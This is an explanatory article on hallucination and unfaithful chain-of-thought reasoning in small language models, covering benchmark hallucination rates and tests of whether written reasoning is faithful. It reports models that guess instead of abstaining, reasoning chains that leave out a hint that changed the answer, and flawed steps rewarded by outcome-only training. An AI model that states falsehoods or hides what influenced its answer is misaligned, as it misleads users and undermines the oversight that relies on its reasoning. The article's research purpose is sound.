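# Hallucination and Unfaithful Reasoning in Small Language Models

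## Small models, written reasoning and four ways it can fail

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A small language model has roughly 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, few enough that it can run on a phone, a laptop or a cheap server. Many small models now write out reasoning before they answer, and readers may take that reasoning as a reason to trust the answer. But the reasoning can be false, go beyond the text the user supplied, or have little to do with how the model reached the answer. Researchers call these faults hallucination and unfaithful reasoning, and they use both terms for several different things.

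### What counts as small, and why people want it

Parameters are the numbers that set how strongly the parts of the network act on one another. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Researchers Care About Small Language Models?* (2025) describes them as adjustable knobs. Training changes them little by little, and they stay fixed when it ends. They store whatever the model has learned about grammar, arithmetic or history. A model with "7B" in its name has about 7 billion parameters, while the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

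There is no agreed size limit for a small model. Published upper limits run from about 5 to 10 billion parameters, according to *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (2026), and some researchers instead define a small model as one that runs at a tolerable speed on consumer hardware. *Less Is More* (2026), which covers putting small models into a mobile application, sets the usual limit at 3 billion. The families it lists include Google DeepMind's Gemma at 1 to 4 billion, Alibaba's Qwen3 from 0.6 billion upward and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini at 3.8 billion. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts models of 7 and 8 billion parameters as large and keeps "small" for those under 2 billion. The range from 0.5 to 9 billion is an eighteenfold difference in size, so a finding about "small models" should give the parameter count.

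Users notice a model's size mainly through the memory it needs. A parameter stored in 16 bits takes two bytes, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes just to hold them. Quantization stores the parameters (or weights) with fewer bits, which reduces the same model to about 8 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, with some loss of precision. Memory use grows almost in proportion to parameter count, as *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) shows for 8-bit models, and larger models generate text more slowly.

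A developer could avoid these limits by sending every request to a large model in a data centre. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* lists the drawbacks: serving costs, dependence on a network, network delay, and a privacy risk once sensitive data leaves the building. A local model works offline and doesn't send its input anywhere, but *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) names logging, disk security and telemetry (the usage data that software reports to its maker) as remaining privacy risks.

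### Written reasoning and where it comes from

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Each sentence or numbered item in it is a step. A user can prompt a model to write one by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question or by including a few worked examples. A reasoning model needs no such prompt, because its developers trained it to write a long chain of thought before answering. This training is the main difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary chat model. The two have nearly the same structure, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

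Writing the steps down can help a model get the answer right. A network does a limited amount of computation for each token, and Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that a single pass cannot do more computation when a problem needs more steps. Once the model has written an intermediate result, later tokens can use it, and the model can write more steps for problems that need them. The model can therefore do its computation through the written steps, but showing that it did so for a particular answer requires a test.

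Supervised fine-tuning is the most direct way to teach a model this habit. Developers collect example texts, in this case questions with written-out solutions, and adjust the model's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to each next token in the examples. This trains the model to imitate false steps as much as true ones, and it doesn't check whether the model could have reached those steps from what it already knows.

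In distillation, a large teacher model writes chains of thought for many questions, and a smaller student model trains on them, typically by supervised fine-tuning that penalises departures from the teacher's text. Developers may first discard chains that end in a wrong answer. Model names often identify both the teacher and the student. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that was trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The student receives only the teacher's text, not the teacher's parameters or whatever knowledge in them helped the teacher produce that text.

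In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts. A scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and training adjusts the parameters to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, which a few lines of code can check in mathematics. A step reward goes to each step and usually comes from an automatic checker called a process reward model. Developers often combine training methods. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning as the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models.

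### One sum, four properties

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of a model that is asked for 15% of 80 and writes, "15% is 0.2; 80 times 0.2 is 12; answer 12." Both steps are wrong, because 15% is 0.15 and 80 times 0.2 is 16, but the errors cancel and the final answer is right. Advani's commentary points out only the first error. The response counts as correct when measured by answer accuracy, the share of final answers that match the known correct ones, and it would also earn a full outcome reward during training.

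Four other properties concern the written steps. Step validity is whether a step is true and follows from what comes before it, regardless of the final answer. Grounding is whether the text the model received supports a step or answer. Reliance is whether the final answer depends on the written steps. Disclosure is whether the written steps mention a cue that changed the answer. Small changes to the sum can make any one of these properties fail while the other three hold.

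To measure step validity, a tester splits the chain into steps and grades each one. For the sum, a calculator is enough to catch both errors. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical checks like this wherever the subject allows them. Prose is harder to grade, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as an error. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) find two standards in use. In factual reasoning, a step is valid if the earlier steps entail it (or at least do not contradict it), while in mathematics it has to be correct. The two standards give different results for the chain "15% is 0.2, so 15% of 80 is 16". The conclusion follows from the previous step but is false, so it fails the definition given above, though a grader who checks only the inference would accept it. Relevance is a separate question, since a step such as "80 is an even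 number" is true but does not help find the answer.

Validity can be the only thing that fails. Suppose the user supplies a shop's price card that contains the same mistakes, "15% is 0.2, and 0.2 of 80 is 12," and the model repeats them. Every step is false, even though the card supports it. If a tester changes the 12 in the second step to 16 and the model then answers 16, the answer does depend on the steps. The chain also doesn't omit a hint, because nobody planted one.

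To test grounding, Nie and colleagues check the answer and each sentence of the chain against the supplied passage, without looking at the correct answer. That last condition matters because text can be true without being supported by the passage. Suppose a passage says that a shop adds sales tax to an item costing 80 dollars but never gives the rate, and the model writes, "The tax is 15%; 15% is 0.15; 80 times 0.15 is 12; answer 12." If the local rate really is 15%, every step is true, the answer is correct, and changing the rate in the first step would change the answer. Only grounding has failed, because the model took the rate from somewhere other than the passage. This may look harmless in a sales tax sum, but it is the most important fault for someone asking what a particular contract or medical record contains.

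Hallucination is plausible text that is either false (a factual hallucination) or unsupported by the supplied text (a grounding failure). A model can avoid both by abstention, which means declining to answer or writing "I don't know". Abstention would have been the right response to the sales tax question because the passage doesn't give the rate.

A reader cannot tell from the written chain alone whether the model relied on it. In the original faulty chain, the answer 12 may have come from the second step, or the model may have recalled that 15% of 80 is 12 and not used the steps it wrote. A tester has to alter the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced a set of such tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut the chain short and ask for the answer at once, insert a mistake and let the model continue from there,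 reword the chain, or replace it with rows of dots. If the answer stays the same however early the cut comes, the later steps did not determine it. Rewording checks whether the benefit comes from information hidden in the particular phrasing, and the dots check whether it comes only from the computation that extra tokens allow. Each test rules out one kind of failure, and Lanham and colleagues do not treat passing any of them as proof of faithfulness.

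Suppose the model solves the sum correctly, writing "15% is 0.15; 80 times 0.15 is 12; answer 12." The tester changes 0.15 to 0.25 in both steps, deletes the result and asks for the answer. A model that uses the steps should now give 20, but this one still gives 12. The original steps were true, the question supports them and no hint is present, so the only failure is that the model did not rely on its steps. However, if the tester lets the model continue writing, it may correct the planted mistake, and an unchanged answer then shows that it did take the steps into account. Deleting text has a similar problem, which Wang and colleagues report from earlier work. The deleted knowledge is still in the model's parameters, so the model may reconstruct the missing step.

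To test disclosure, a tester leaves the chain unedited and asks the model the same question twice, once plain and once with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain answer. Only when the hint changes the answer does the tester check whether the chain mentions it. Suppose the model answers 16 to the plain question. Given the remark "A professor thinks the answer is 12", it writes the faultless chain with 0.15 and answers 12, without mentioning the professor. The steps are true and the question supports them. Changing 0.15 to 0.25 would change the answer to 20, so the answer also depends on the steps. Only disclosure has failed, and someone who saw only the second response would find nothing wrong with it.

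In that last case the hint affected the answer through the steps, by making the model more likely to choose the right conversion. Researchers therefore dispute what it means when a chain does not mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that the chain may be incomplete, leaving out an influence while still reporting steps that the answer depends on. The objection seems right, and it is a reason to keep disclosure separate from reliance. Disclosure still matters, because an incomplete chain does not tell a reader whether the professor's opinion swayed the model.

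Much of the literature calls all of this "faithfulness". Nie and colleagues use the word for grounding. Lanham and colleagues and Nwadike and colleagues use it for chains that reflect how the model reached its answer, which they assess through reliance. Studies with planted hints use it for disclosure. Lee and Hockenmaier record another common usage that covers both grounding and validity, and Wang and colleagues warn that researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's own reasoning. Two papers can therefore report opposite effects of model size on "faithfulness" without contradicting each other.

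### Automatic judges

Reliance tests mostly need no judgement, since a program can compare the answers before and after an edit. Testing the other three properties usually requires judgement when the material is prose. There is too much prose for people to read, so researchers have another language model do the grading, giving it the step, perhaps a passage, and a set of instructions. The grader's output depends on choices unrelated to the model under test.

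The scoring rule affects which chains count as flawed. Advani has judges give each step 1, 0.5 or 0, averages the scores over the chain, and calls the chain flawed if the average is below 0.8. One wrong step therefore makes a four-step chain flawed, with a score of 0.75, but not a six-step chain, which scores 0.83. Nie and colleagues' measure for whole chains requires every sentence to pass, which makes longer chains more likely to fail. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of passing, a chain of 20 sentences would pass only 36% of the time. Researchers also divide chains into steps differently, with some splitting them at sentences, others at blank lines, and others asking a language model to split them.

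The judge's own mistakes come on top of that. Say that it accepts a share *a* of the valid steps and wrongly accepts a share *b* of the invalid ones. If a model's true rate of valid steps is *p*, the judge will report

*ap* + *b*(1 − *p*) = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*.

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.2, two models with true rates of 50% and 70% are measured at 55% and 69%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, but the order is still correct, as it is whenever *a* is larger than *b* and both are the same for the two models. A judge's comparisons therefore deserve more trust than its absolute rates.

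The condition that *a* and *b* stay the same can fail. A judge may be more lenient toward errors in fluent prose than in clumsy prose, and fluency tends to vary with model size. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) used three automatic classifiers to check whether identical chains acknowledged a hint. One searched for word patterns, one added language-model judges to that search, and one was a separate judge that assessed whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The overall rates differed. The gap between the second and third classifiers also varied from model to model, and for two models the one that was stricter overall was more lenient. A comparison is therefore most trustworthy when the same judge graded both models under the same instructions and the difference between the models is large compared with the disagreement between judges.

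## The argument from limited capacity to unreliable steps

The obvious explanation for bad written reasoning in a small model is that the model has too few parameters to do better. That explanation rests on five premises:

1. **Storage.** A model can hold a limited number of facts, roughly in proportion to its parameter count.
2. **Serial computation.** A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, has a fixed number of layers. It can do only so many dependent operations before it has to write something down.
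3. **Accumulation.** A long chain is right only if every step is right, so a small error rate per step becomes a large one per chain.
4. **Pressure to produce.** Training and grading reward a guess over "I don't know", so the model fills gaps in its knowledge with plausible text.
5. **Other routes.** A model can often reach the right answer by recall, a shortcut or luck, so training does not weed out the bad steps.

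The argument has one conclusion about step validity, that a small model's steps will often be false, and another about reliance, that its answers will often not depend on those steps. A premise that supports one conclusion may not support the other.

### How many facts fit

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual information models can store by training them from scratch on invented biographies. The biographies gave each imaginary person a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in English sentences. No pattern could help a model guess a random birth date, so the researchers could use a model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. Once training had presented each fact about 1,000 times, models of many shapes and sizes held about 2 bits per parameter.

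Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random sequences of tokens rather than facts. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They measured how many bits a trained model saved when compressing its training sequences, and enlarged the training set until the total stopped rising, at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. They call this a lower bound, because training may not find the best use of the parameters. Their models had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so applying the figure to a billion-parameter model is at least a fiftyfold extrapolation.

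A 1-billion-parameter model would hold 2 billion bits (250 megabytes) at 2 bits per parameter, or 3.6 billion bits (450 megabytes) at 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing one of Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary people, including the name, takes about 50 bits, so the lower figure is enough for roughly 40 million of them. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. On these numbers, limited storage is not obviously the reason a model of several billion parameters gets a fact wrong.

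Real training falls well short of the ceiling, though. When Allen-Zhu and Li presented each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. When they also mixed in seven junk tokens for every useful one, capacity for the useful facts fell by another factor of 20, which would leave our 1-billion-parameter model with room for about a million people. Putting a special token in front of the useful text reduced that loss to a factor of two. Quantization to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but with the one method they tried, quantization to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits of knowledge per parameter. The storage premise is therefore strongest for rare facts in a compressed model.

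The two estimates measure different things, since one is about facts that a model can retrieve and the other is about raw compression of noise. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) nevertheless combines them into a single range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and its own family of transformers, and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. In all three experiments, capacity grew roughly in line with parameter count, and that result seems much more reliable than any particular constant.

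The storage premise predicts that a small model will more often lack a fact that a step of written reasoning needs. But many steps need no rare facts. For example, "15% is 0.15" appears often enough in training text that even a very small model can store it. Lacking a fact also does not by itself make a model write a false one, since the model could abstain. The argument therefore also needs the premise about pressure to produce.

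### How much a model can compute without writing

When a transformer computes its next token, information only moves up through the layers. If each operation depends on the previous one, the number of layers limits how many operations the model can do in one pass. Writing out an intermediate result avoids this limit because the result enters the next pass at the bottom layer.

Three theoretical papers make this argument precise. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng and colleagues (2023) proved that a transformer of fixed depth cannot directly output the answers to arithmetic expressions or systems of linear equations at every problem length unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in that length. A transformer of fixed size can solve the same problems if it writes out the intermediate results. The impossibility result assumes a widely believed conjecture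 about what shallow circuits can compute.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, showed that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how long its chain of thought is. A chain that grows only with the logarithm of the input length adds little. One that grows in proportion to the input is enough for any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading, such as keeping track of which object is in which box. With a chain of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Li and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer of constant depth that writes T steps can do the work of any logic circuit with about T gates.

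These theorems are about what a model could compute with some setting of its parameters. They do not show that training finds that setting, or that a trained model writes the steps the proof requires. They describe what happens as problems grow without limit, so they give no maximum number of operations for a model with, say, 28 layers. They also do not show whether a model that could answer directly will still use the steps it writes.

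*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) reports an experiment in which models had to track four lettered boxes through a series of swaps. None of the models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, did noticeably better than chance on four or more swaps when they had to answer without writing steps. This practical limit seems to come from what the models learned, since depth alone doesn't explain it. A network could in principle combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. Five rounds would cover 24 swaps, and these models have dozens of layers.

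It also barely separates small models from larger ones, since all of them fail at four swaps. Size made a difference only for problems with two swaps, where direct accuracy rose from 9% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to 58% with 14 billion. Far larger models have similar gaps. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports ten trials in which DeepSeek-V3, a model with about 600 billion parameters, was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1.

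The serial-computation premise therefore fits poorly in an argument for unfaithful reasoning. If a model cannot solve a problem without writing steps, its above-chance accuracy must depend on writing them, which is a reason to expect the model to rely on its written steps. The premise predicts false steps only indirectly, when a model attempts too many operations in one written step.

### How small errors add up

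If each step is right with probability *p*, given that all earlier steps were right, a chain of *n* steps is entirely right with probability *pⁿ*. In Xin's experiment, when the models wrote out the boxes after every swap, Qwen3-1.7B answered 44.7% of the 24-swap problems correctly and Qwen3-4B answered 85.0%. Taking the 24th root gives *p* = 0.967 for the smaller model and 0.993 for the larger, or error rates of about 3.3% and 0.7% per step. Both models would therefore appear nearly always right if graded on single steps. At the same error rates, they would get 3% and 51% of 100-step chains entirely right.

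The example fits the capacity argument well, but the pair of models is favourable to it. Qwen3-8B scored only 69.3%, an implied error rate of 1.5% per step, which is worse than the 4-billion-parameter model's. Compression may be part of the reason. Xin loaded models that did not fit in 16 gigabytes with 4-bit weights, and doing the same to Qwen3-4B lowered its score to 67.7%. But compression can't be the whole reason, because the 8-billion-parameter base model (the version before post-training) scored 84.7%. Parameter count is also a poor guide to accuracy across model families. Llama 3.1 8B scored 42.0% and Gemma 3 4B scored 30.0%, so their implied error rates per step are five and seven times that of Qwen3-4B.

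The formula also assumes that *p* is the same at every step. Xin's figures allow a rough check of this. Besides the 24-swap scores, Xin reports how often a chain was correct up to a chosen intermediate step, over problems of 2 to 24 swaps. If those steps were spread evenly along the chains, an error rate of 0.7% per step predicts that 96% of Qwen3-4B's partial chains would be correct, which matches Xin's figure. For Gemma 3 4B, the implied rate of 4.9% predicts 78%, but the actual figure was 94%. Most of Gemma's errors must therefore come late in a chain or in the longer problems, so the 4.9% is an average of a low error rate in short problems and a much higher one somewhere in the long ones. One possible cause is that the worked examples in the prompt had only two, three or four swaps.

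The formula is also inaccurate when some problems are harder than others. If a model never errs on half of its problems and errs on 10% of steps in the other half, its average step accuracy is 95%. The formula then gives a success rate of 0.95²⁴, or 29%, on 24-step chains. The actual rate would be 54%, because the model always succeeds on the easy half. When errors cluster in this way, extrapolating from average step accuracy underestimates the success rate on long chains.

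Self-correction would change the estimate more. The formula assumes that a chain never recovers from its first error. If a model errs at 3.3% of steps, as Qwen3-1.7B apparently does, but each step after an error has a 20% chance of correcting it, the last of 24 steps would be right about 86% of the time, against 45% without repairs. Xin tested for repair by planting a wrong arrangement in the chain, and no model returned to the true sequence in more than 6% of cases, so the formula's assumption is nearly right for this task.

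That result probably doesn't carry over to ordinary mathematics. The planted arrangement of boxes is a possible one, so it doesn't look wrong, and a model could recover only by redoing every swap from the start. But an arithmetic slip often conflicts with numbers still in the question. Xin uses this difference to explain why other researchers found larger models better at recovering from planted errors in mathematics. Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, the long reasoning in which self-correction would be most likely to appear.

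A shorter chain has fewer steps over which errors can accumulate, but each step has to do more, and the model can do only a limited amount of serial computation per step. Splitting one step into two improves reliability whenever each half succeeds with a probability above the square root of the original step's. Qwen3-4B gets two swaps right 46% of the time when it has to answer directly, while two written steps at 99.3% each would succeed almost 99% of the time.

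### Why a model guesses when it could abstain

Kalai and colleagues give a mathematical account of why language models state falsehoods when they lack knowledge. Their argument builds on Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) and compares writing text with the simpler task of judging whether a given text is valid.

Let *V* be the set of valid texts and *E* the set of plausible but false ones. The judging task presents texts one at a time. Half come from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are random picks from *E*. Any language model can act as a judge by calling a text valid if the probability it assigns to that text is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of false texts. If *m* is the share of cases that it misjudges and *err* is the share of false texts in its own output, then

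*err* ≥ 2*m* − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*.

The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of training text that the model would classify as valid and the share of its own output that it would classify as valid.

The factor of 2 arises because a misjudged false text has a weight of 1/(2|*E*|) in the judging task, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|*E*|, more than twice that weight. The remaining mistakes are valid texts to which the model assigns a probability below the threshold of 1/|*E*|. A calibrated model puts about as much total probability on texts below the threshold as the training data does. The valid texts among them can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, so the rest must be on false texts.

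A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so the middle term is about 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday claims and has a *δ* of 2% must produce false dates at least 17% of the time. The same reasoning gives a bound from the training data alone. If 20% of the birthdays in the data occur exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% wrong after pretraining and before any further training.

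That last bound holds for any learning algorithm and any model size, so it cannot explain why a small model would be worse than a large one. Size matters in another version of the inequality, where *m* is the lowest misjudgement rate that any model of a given kind could achieve. If a larger design can represent everything a smaller one can, its minimum is no higher, so the guaranteed error rate can only stay the same or rise as models shrink. Kalai and colleagues work this out for trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two. After "was completely out of", such a model has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time. They do not calculate the minimum for any modern model, so the theory doesn't establish how much worse a 1-billion-parameter model has to be than one with 8 billion.

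The inequality is also about models straight out of pretraining. Later training could teach a model to abstain, which would make it miscalibrated in the sense of *δ* and free it from the bound. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of scoring. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At *t* = 0.75 a mistake loses three points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 75% confident. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) restates the case against accuracy-only scoring.

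OpenAI's summary of its research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), contains an objection to the capacity argument. A small model with no ability in Māori can answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some ability has to work out how confident it should be. A small model may therefore recognize its limits more easily. According to the post, being calibrated also takes much less computation than being accurate.

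The objection is right that a model can lack an answer without giving a wrong one, and a table in the same post supports this. On a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%, so the two models knew about equally much. But o4-mini got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got only 26% wrong because it declined to answer 52% of the questions.

The Māori example, though, is weak support for a general claim about small models. It describes total ignorance of an easily recognised subject, whereas small models mostly have patchy knowledge of subjects, like the model that knows some Māori. Calibration in the inequality's sense does not prevent false statements either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model spreading its probability evenly over all texts has a *δ* of zero, and nearly everything such a model wrote would be false. A small model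 needs the ability to notice low confidence and the training to act on it. The post gives no measurements of either by model size.

Applying this argument to written steps also requires an assumption, because Kalai and colleagues analyse whole responses. They allow a response to count as an error if it contains a single falsehood, and a chain of thought can be treated the same way. An outcome reward plausibly creates the same pressure within a chain. A model that stops at step 3 because it is uncertain of a fact gets no reward, while one that makes up the fact and continues may still reach the right answer.

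### Right answers that bad steps do not prevent

Flawed chains like the one in Advani's sum earn a full outcome reward more often when the right answer is easier to reach without valid reasoning. Suppose a model's valid chains always end in the right answer and its flawed chains do so a quarter of the time, as they would by blind guessing among four options. If half of the chains are valid, then out of every 100 chains, 50 valid ones and about 12 flawed ones earn the reward, so one in five rewarded chains is flawed. If a weaker model writes only 20 valid chains in 100, then 20 flawed ones also earn the reward, and half of the chains that training reinforces are flawed.

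Limited capacity does make this problem worse, but "unpunished" is too strong a word. In both cases a valid chain earns the reward four times as often as a flawed one, so training still favours valid chains. This preference disappears only when flawed chains succeed about as often as valid ones, for example because the model remembers the answer. It is strongest where guessing rarely works. Four boxes can be arranged in 24 ways, so a blind guess succeeds about 4% of the time, and a model that has lost track of the boxes will almost always miss the reward.

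### Which conclusion each premise supports

Limited storage, accumulating errors and pressure to produce an answer all support the prediction that small models write more false steps, most strongly in combination. A missing fact leads to a false step only if the model guesses, and occasional false steps ruin a long chain only if the model doesn't repair them. These reasons don't show whether a model relies on the steps it writes. For example, a model that invents a birth date and then correctly works out the person's age from it has relied entirely on a false step.

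Only the premise that models have other routes to an answer predicts that they rely little on their steps, and that premise is not specific to small models. A larger model remembers more answers and can compute more without writing it out, as the two-swap problems show, so it has more ways to answer without its steps. Small models' answers depend more on luck. When a problem is too long for a model to solve directly, the need for serial computation increases its reliance on the steps. If capacity were all that mattered, we would expect false steps to become rarer as models grow. Reliance would depend on how hard the problem is for the model, and it could fall with size on easy problems while staying high on long ones.

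The five premises also omit one way a small model might fail to rely on its steps. It may write a correct intermediate result but be unable to carry out the next operation on it. Its answer would then depend little on what it wrote, even though it had no other way to reach the correct answer.

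## Wrong facts without a source text: how error rates change with size

A closed-book question provides no source text, so a model can use only its parameters. Such questions can test two premises of the capacity argument separately. Limited storage should affect how often the model is right, while pressure to answer should affect what it does when it lacks the fact.

### Three rates from one set of answers

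Suppose a small model and a large one each receive the same 100 questions. All the figures in this table are invented:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
| Declined to answer | 60 | 20 |
| Share correct | 20% | 50% |
| Share wrong among all questions | 20% | 30% |
| Share wrong among questions not answered correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Share wrong among questions attempted | 50% | 37.5% |

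The share correct, or accuracy, measures how much the model can recall. The share wrong among all questions is how often a user will get a false answer. The share wrong among questions not answered correctly measures how readily the model guesses when it doesn't know, and Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, call this the hallucination rate. The three are linked by a simple formula:

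share wrong = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

For the small model, that is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. A model can therefore give fewer wrong answers either by knowing more or by guessing less.

The small model in the table gives less than half as many correct answers as the large one, but it also gives fewer wrong answers and has a lower hallucination rate. When it does answer, it is wrong 50% of the time, compared with 37.5% for the large model. Some papers use "hallucination rate" for this share of attempted answers that are wrong, so which of the two models has the higher rate depends on the definition. Below, the term always has Jackson and colleagues' meaning.

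### Trivia questions from 2 to 12 billion parameters

*Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, February 2026) tested a way of training models to check their own answers. For comparison, it also tested the ordinary chat versions of the same models, at two sizes from each of four families, on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. All values are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the paper's figures.

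| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 58.5 | 40.8 | 0.7 | 98 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.1 | 42.8 | 0.1 | over 99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.8 | 23.1 | 0.1 | over 99 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.5 | 40.5 | 4.0 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.1 | 32.2 | 0.8 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 63.5 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.9 | 14.8 | 5.3 | 74 |

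In every family the larger model got 12 to 20 points more right and gave fewer wrong answers. The hallucination rate behaved differently. It hardly moved in the two Gemma families, where both sizes guess at nearly everything, and it rose in the other two. Compared with the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the 8-billion one got 16.4 points more right, but its wrong answers fell by only 6.6 points. The rest of the gain came from answering questions of the kind that the smaller model declined. (The two Llama models also come from different releases, so size isn't the only difference between them.)

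Error rates differ as much between model families as between model sizes. Llama 3.2 3B gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Gemma 3 12B, which is four times its size and answered considerably more questions correctly.

### Harder questions and newer models

TriviaQA is fairly easy, since even the smallest of these models answers more than half of its questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built AA-Omniscience to be much harder. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software, each with a short, exact answer that only an expert is likely to know. The prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, so guessing goes against its instructions.

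Among models with published parameters, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size but that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 scored higher on their overall index than some models of similar or larger size. Among commercial models of undisclosed size, a more accurate model can also have a higher hallucination rate. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had 39% and 81%. By the formula above, Haiku gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions and GPT-5 to about 49%.

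The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that declines every question scores zero. In November 2025, a score of zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family gives a more recent comparison by size. Artificial Analysis (2026), in a post of 5 March, reported an accuracy of 12.8%, a hallucination rate of 80% and an index of −57 for the 4-billion-parameter model. The 9-billion-parameter model had an index of −56 and a hallucination rate of about 82%, which together imply an accuracy of about 14%. More than doubling the parameters therefore raised accuracy by one or two points and did not lower the hallucination rate.

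On 13 April Artificial Analysis (2026) gave an index of −42 for Qwen3.5 27B and −45 for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Greater knowledge alone could explain the Qwen models' whole rise from −56 to −42, because a model that still guessed on 80% of the questions it couldn't answer would score −42 with an accuracy of 21%. The index alone therefore doesn't show whether larger Qwen models hallucinate less readily.

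These scores are not comparable with the latest ones, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the revised test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. No model known to be small has yet achieved a similarly low rate.

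### One size, two refusal policies

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) report a real case like the invented one in *HalluLens*. They generated 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages at ten levels of difficulty, based on how central each page is in the web of links. They assumed that every model had seen Wikipedia in training, so they counted any refusal as a failure. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders on about 96% of them.

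Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the questions, got about 9% right and got about 8% wrong. Llama 3.1 70B declined 52%, got 30% right and got 18% wrong. The smaller model therefore had a hallucination rate of about 9%, against 26% for the larger, although it got less than a third as many questions right. When it did answer, it was wrong 48% of the time, against 37% for the larger model. The 405-billion-parameter model had a hallucination rate of 17%, so the rate did not consistently rise or fall with size.

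Hallucination rates can also differ between models with the same parameter count. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, but it declined only 20% of the questions and got 40% right and 40% wrong, so its hallucination rate was 67%, compared with 26% for Llama 3.1 70B. That difference is much larger than any between the three sizes of Llama 3.1.

Bang and colleagues conclude that larger models in a family generally refuse less, but in their figures Qwen2.5 14B refused slightly more often than Qwen2.5 7B, and Llama 3.1 405B more often than Llama 3.1 70B. When they did answer, the larger models were wrong less often in each of the four families with published parameter counts, if Llama 3.3 is treated as separate from Llama 3.1.

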